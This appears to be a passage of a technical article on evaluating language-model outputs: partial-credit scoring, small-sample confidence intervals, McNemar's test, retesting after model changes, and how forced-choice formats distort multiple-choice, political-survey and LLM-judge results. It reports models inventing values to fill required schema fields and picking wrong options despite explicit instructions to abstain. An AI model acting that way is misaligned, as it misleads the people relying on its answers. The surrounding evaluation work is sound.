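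Strict matching can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the key. Singh and colleagues publish a softer score alongside their exact one, giving partial credit for shared words. For complaints, the developer can list a few acceptable wordings in the answer key and have a person decide the rest. The key also needs checking. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their text records still contained errors after review by people and a model, and they corrected the errors they found. At that rate, about one ticket in a set of 40 would contain an error.

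The free-text format produces 80 short answers, few enough for a person to read. A model can judge them instead, but agreement rates overstate how reliable such judges are. Usman's two judges agreed 93% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated running significance tests directly on an LLM judge's scores and found that false positives were common. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". Arawjo proposes having people label a random sample of at least 15 items, then using it to estimate the judge's bias and correct the results.

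Scoring by field and scoring by record also each show errors that the other hides. On Singh and colleagues' text records, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of individual values right but only 48.6% of whole records. The field-level figure matters more if a program uses the fields separately, and the record-level figure matters more if one wrong field makes the whole record unusable.

Once the system is live, field-level review can save work by letting a person check one doubtful value instead of a whole record. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) uses a second model to list only the fields that may be wrong, or return an empty list if it finds none. The list can help direct a reviewer's attention, but it is still a model's judgment and needs the same testing.

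### How much 40 tickets can show

If a model fabricates nothing in 40 trials, its true fabrication rate could still be about 9%. A model with that rate would fabricate nothing in 40 trials about 2% of the time.

The 9% comes from the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

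When $\hat{p}$ is 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n + z^2)$. For 40 trials, that is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%. More trials narrow the range:

| Trials with no fabrication | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 40 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1.0% |

When a model fabricates nothing in 40 trials, the more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fabricates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this kind of approximation usually makes error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In Arawjo's simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items, the Wilson interval did best for yes-or-no results. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, were too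 narrow in nearly every case.

These calculations assume that the tickets are independent. Ten variants each of four tickets provide far less information than tickets from 40 separate customers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small maths model. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 51% of the time.

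The loss depends on $\rho$, which measures how alike results from one source tend to be. If each source supplies $m$ items, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Qiu's $\rho$ was about 0.74 for the maths templates, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software project, $\rho$ was typically about 0.03. Repeated runs of one ticket raise the same problem, so it is usually better to run new tickets than to repeat old ones.

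### Comparing two formats on the same tickets

Suppose the model answers 40 original tickets in free text and then in JSON. Twelve answers go from right to wrong, three go from wrong to right, and the other 25 are either right both times or wrong both times.

McNemar's test uses only the 15 tickets that changed. If the format made no difference, each of them would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like the toss of a coin. The test therefore asks how often 15 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3, in either direction:

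$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{0} + \binom{15}{1} + \binom{15}{2} + \binom{15}{3}}{2^{15}} = 2 \times \frac{576}{32768} \approx 0.035$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3.5% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that JSON lowered accuracy. The 3.5% figure doesn't mean there is a 96.5% chance that the format did harm, and it doesn't measure the size of the harm. A net loss of nine answers is 22.5 percentage points on 40 tickets but less than one point on 1,000.

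This is the exact version of the test, which the software library *evalci* (2026) uses when fewer than 25 items change. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here mid-p gives 0.021.

Three fields and three pairs of formats give nine comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the format had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 37%. It is best to choose the most important comparison in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up. A developer who adjusts the wording after each run should also keep some tickets back for a final test, because the prompt may work better on the tickets used to adjust it than on new ones.

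### When to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of test cases whenever the model, provider or prompt changes. The tests are meant to detect new errors or weaker refusals, so the outputs don't have to match earlier ones word for word. A change to the output schema is an equally good reason to run them.

In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that when a prompt had missing data, Claude 3.5 Haiku filled in the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON. A program that relied on either behavior could break after a model upgrade. The same check found that a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The cause may have been an unannounced change in the service or random variation, but the result is a reason to repeat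 the test occasionally, even when nothing has visibly changed.

Companies that host the same open-weight model may compress it differently or support different context lengths (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026), so results from one host may not hold for another.

Turning on a provider's structured-output mode is also a change worth testing. In ExtractBench, it lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because all the providers rejected a résumé schema that had worked in 62% of attempts when it was in the prompt. In SO-Bench, the GPT-5 and Gemini models generally did better with the schema in the prompt than with structured-output mode, on about 1,200 image tasks that both OpenAI's and Google's services supported. But in Singh and colleagues' smaller test on meeting transcripts, the mode changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

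Each saved result should include the exact model version, provider, schema, prompt, settings and date. Without these, the developer can't tell what changed.

### A filled-in example for the ticket schema

This table shows invented numbers for 40 original tickets and their 40 copies in each format. The required-only version is the original ticket schema, including its minimum of three complaints. A list of complaints counts as correct only if it has every true complaint and nothing else.

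| Field and format | Copies: invented | Copies: abstained | Copies: invalid | Originals: right | Originals: wrong | Originals: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, free text | 3 | 37 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentiment, fallback | 2 | 37 | 1 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| Sentiment, required only | 38 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Complaints, free text | 1 | 39 | 0 | 34 | 5 | 1 |
| Complaints, fallback | 1 | 38 | 1 | 33 | 5 | 2 |
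| Complaints, required only | 30 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Quote, free text | 0 | 40 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Quote, fallback | 0 | 39 | 1 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| Quote, required only | 4 | 34 | 2 | 38 | 2 | 0 |

(No output was invalid on the originals. With required fields only, the abstentions are disclaimers written as text.)

The free-text rows show that this model usually notices missing information, so the inventions in the required-only rows come mainly from the schema.

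The minimum for complaints should go, because without it the number of correct lists rises from 12 to 33 and the number of invented ones falls from 30 to 1.

The quote field should allow `null`. Requiring a quote yields three more right answers, but it produces 34 disclaimers where `null` belongs. With the fallback, the model invented no quotes, though the true rate could be as high as 9%, or 13% if the one invalid output contained an invented quote. Testing 380 copies would narrow that range, but checking each quote against the ticket takes less work.

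Whether the fallback is worth having for sentiment depends on how many real tickets lack an answer. Half of the test tickets do, but the real share may be far lower. If it is 5%, the fallback loses about 71 right labels per 1,000 tickets and avoids about 69 wrong ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong label does at least slightly more harm than a right one does good. If it is 20%, the fallback loses 60 and avoids 200, so it is worth having even if a wrong label does only a third as much harm as a right one does good. The loss of right labels is also uncertain. If four tickets worsened and one improved, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.375.

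A help desk that uses the label to decide which customers to call first should therefore add the fallback, but one that uses it only for a monthly chart and rarely gets a ticket without text could reasonably leave it out.

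## Judging evaluations that force models to pick an answer

Developers also choose models based on published test results, which a fixed answer format can affect. A multiple-choice test works like a closed list without a fallback. A model that would have rejected the question in free text is still recorded as answering A, B, C or D, much as GPT-5.5 filled in PhantomFill's required fields after declining to answer in prose.

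### Questions with no right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested whether models that can solve a problem also notice when the correct answer is missing from the options. They took 1,118 maths questions with ten options each, deleted the correct option, and let the model choose one of the other nine or answer ABSTAIN. The prompt told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct, and said that a correct answer scored 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.

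The models had first answered the original questions three times. The last column below covers only the questions that a model got right all three times, so not knowing the maths explains little of the results there.

| Model | Right on the original questions (%) | Chose a wrong option once the right one was gone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 12.8 |
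| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 45.5 |

Small differences between the top rows mean little, because each model solved a different set of questions and the reasoning settings differed (low for GPT-5, medium for Sonnet 5). Kim and Jung had already removed 119 questions with a doubtful answer key or a second acceptable option, such as a ratio of 15:60 where the key had 1:4.

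Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show how a model can solve a problem and still choose wrongly. In one, it calculated a sum as 1.58198, found that 1.581 wasn't an option, and picked 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't an option, and picked 6, the answer to a related problem, as the intended answer. A student who suspected a misprint might do the same, but that would break the rules here because the prompt said what to do when no choice was correct. These answers also fit the suggestion in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) that a model may pick the best available option without treating it as uniquely right.

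Kim and Jung varied the penalty and the instruction for six of the models. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that penalties don't affect the models than it may seem, because the reward stayed at 4 points. Under the decision rule from the section on fallbacks, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 11% with the smallest penalty and above 33% with the largest. If a model's estimate is that the examiner probably wanted the closest option, it should answer in both cases.

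The instruction mattered much more:

| Instruction about abstaining | Gemini 3.0 Flash (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scoring rule | 31.2 | 23.5 | 41.1 |
| Abstain if unsure | 32.5 | 21.5 | 48.2 |
| Abstain if no choice is correct | 9.1 | 12.8 | 27.6 |

The instruction "Abstain if unsure" had little effect on Gemini, perhaps because a model that has just solved the problem is no longer unsure. Naming the fault in the question worked better, as naming the failure did when tool results were broken.

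The rates may be higher outside maths. In a set of 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved before the right option was removed. But the test can't detect over-abstention, because abstaining was always correct on the altered questions and wasn't offered on the originals. Ling and colleagues did find over-abstention when they added "unknown" to answerable questions.

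Kim and Jung build on an earlier test from *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024), which gave models simple additions with two wrong answers and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A model scored if it pointed out the problem or gave the true sum anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might be missing, and 0.1% of the time without the warning. GPT-4o hardly ever did, with or without the warning. Both models got every sum right when one of the two options was correct.

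A score near zero partly reflects obedience, since the instruction ruled out any useful reply. But even when Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B always objected.

They also argue that training models to be helpful can weaken this kind of judgment, but their results are mixed. Without the warning, Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 99% as a base model to 16% after training on human preferences. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction tuning, then rose to 100% after preference training.

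### Surveys of political opinions and values

An opinion questionnaire has no correct answers, but it may omit the answer a model would have chosen. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks whether respondents agree with 62 propositions and offers no neutral answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice.

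Without the forcing instruction, four of ten models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and even the most compliant model gave one only 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were refusals.

Röttger and colleagues then had two models write free text, such as a blog post about the proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction. The free-text prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the difference comes from writing a passage instead of picking a label, not from permission to stay neutral. Rewording the free-text prompt also made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

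Those models are now old, but newer work has found similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models act on the values they state. The models chose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose an action in dilemmas where values conflict. When the questions about values also allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", the models gave one of those answers 48.2% to 100% of the time.

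How consistent a model seemed depended on the answer format. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 when neither set of questions allowed a neutral answer, and about 0.7 when only the questions about values did. When the dilemmas allowed one too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so that last result is based only on the remaining choices. They interpret neutral answers as a sign of weak or uncertain preferences. Some may be, but "Depends" is also a sensible reply to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, and models may pick it out of habit, as they seem to do with "unknown".

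The format can also change which model looks most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same questions to three small models as multiple choice, agreement scales and open questions, and the ranking of the models changed with the format. In one item, a boy fears failing because maths is too hard, and a girl asks for a more advanced class. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list and strongly disagreed that it was the boy, but in free text it gave the answer that matches the story, "The boy".

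Researchers still disagree about whether forced formats create the left-wing lean that many studies report. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that they may, because the one model it tested gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 Swedish election issues, and GPT's writing was mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them. Both results show what models do by default, but not which side a model would take if it had to choose.

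Two forced tests can also give different results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire, and they agreed most with parties on the left. Eight leading models then voted yes or no on 48 real referendums, and most of them agreed most with centrist parties. Part of the shift may come from the number of possible answers, which was four on the questionnaire and two on the referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. A yes-or-no format records these votes as opposition to each policy, but they look more like a general reluctance to approve change.

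Some forced results hold up when models can reason first. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias, six of seven models leaned the same way whether they reasoned freely or had to answer at once. They had to choose A or B in both cases, so the test doesn't show whether they would have expressed a preference without being forced to. Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026) cites one that found models' survey answers look close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, and another that found cultural leanings grew stronger without fixed choices.

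### When a model judge must give one rating

Researchers choose which model to use as a judge by comparing each model's ratings with people's. But a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who must tick one box can't record both readings.

Suppose 100 people rate two comments, and those who would accept either rating split evenly when forced to choose. (The numbers are invented.)

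| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept only "toxic" | 40 | 55 |
| Would accept only "not toxic" | 30 | 45 |
| Would accept either | 30 | 0 |
| Forced to choose: "toxic" | 55 | 55 |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 70 | 55 |

A filter that removes comments when at least 60% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable rating should remove the first comment and keep the second, but nobody could tell this from the forced ratings, which are identical for both. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that nobody can determine from forced ratings which ratings people would have accepted, unless the task tells raters what to do when several ratings fit.

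Forcing raters to pick one answer affects the choice of judge because people and models break ties differently. If a person and a model would both accept either rating, but the person ticks "not toxic" and the model ticks "toxic", their answers count as a disagreement. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a judge by forced ratings gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by ratings that allowed several answers. In an earlier version of the paper with eight models, forced ratings of toxicity put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small came first when several answers were allowed.

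These are worst cases, and on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. The datasets contained only forced ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other ratings those people would have accepted. That simulation affects the size of the loss but not the tie-breaking problem.

The first proposed remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters can tick every rating they find reasonable. For an existing set of forced ratings, collecting both a forced rating and all reasonable ratings on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

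Asking a judge which of two answers is better creates a similar problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave pairs of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the answers directly, they still named a winner, and often named a different one when asked again.

But comparing two answers directly can also find real differences that scoring them separately misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better but GPT-5 had given both the same score. When asked to compare the two answers, GPT-5 chose one in 97.9% of pairs and was right in 78.5% of those. The prompt allowed ties, so the gain came from comparing the answers, not from forcing a choice.

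LLM judges seem to use a tie option somewhat sensibly. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges saw each pair of summaries in both orders. The pairs they called equal both times were slightly more alike than the pairs where they named a winner both times. Some judges used the tie option more than others.

### The case for forcing a choice

Forced answers are easy to score and to compare across hundreds of models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on these grounds, but limits its conclusions to positions on that test. Free text takes more work because a person or another model has to interpret it, though this takes less work than it used to. When Röttger and colleagues checked 200 responses, GPT-4 matched the human labels at least 99% of the time.

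A better argument for forcing a choice is that open questions let a model avoid the subject. In 95% of the invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues sampled, the model stressed that it couldn't hold opinions. That disclaimer is weak evidence of how the same model would rank job applicants, where it has to put someone first.

Forced choices can follow a consistent pattern. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on choices between pairs of outcomes, and a single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behavior, so consistent answers to forced questions may not carry over to other tasks.

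Forcing a model to pick an answer is clearly right when the real system will also force a choice. For example, a help desk whose schema has three sentiment labels and no fallback needs to know which label the model picks when it must choose one of the three.

### Questions to ask about a forced-choice result

1. **Could the model abstain?** The prompt matters as much as the list of options. Kim and Jung offered ABSTAIN under every instruction, but Gemini 3.0 Flash used it far more when the prompt said that there might be no correct choice.

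2. **How did the study score abstentions?** Leaving them out can distort a result, just as leaving out invalid outputs can distort a fabrication rate. Barmettler counted unreadable questionnaire answers as neutral, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the referendum results because it had refused 98% of the votes in the main test. A reader who saw only the final chart wouldn't know that Gemini had mostly declined to vote.

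3. **Does the answer survive in free text?** The check should use the same questions, several wordings and no demand to take a side. If the model then argues both sides, the original result describes only what it picks when it must choose. That may be all a developer needs for a classifier, but it is poor evidence of what the model will tell a user who asks an open question.
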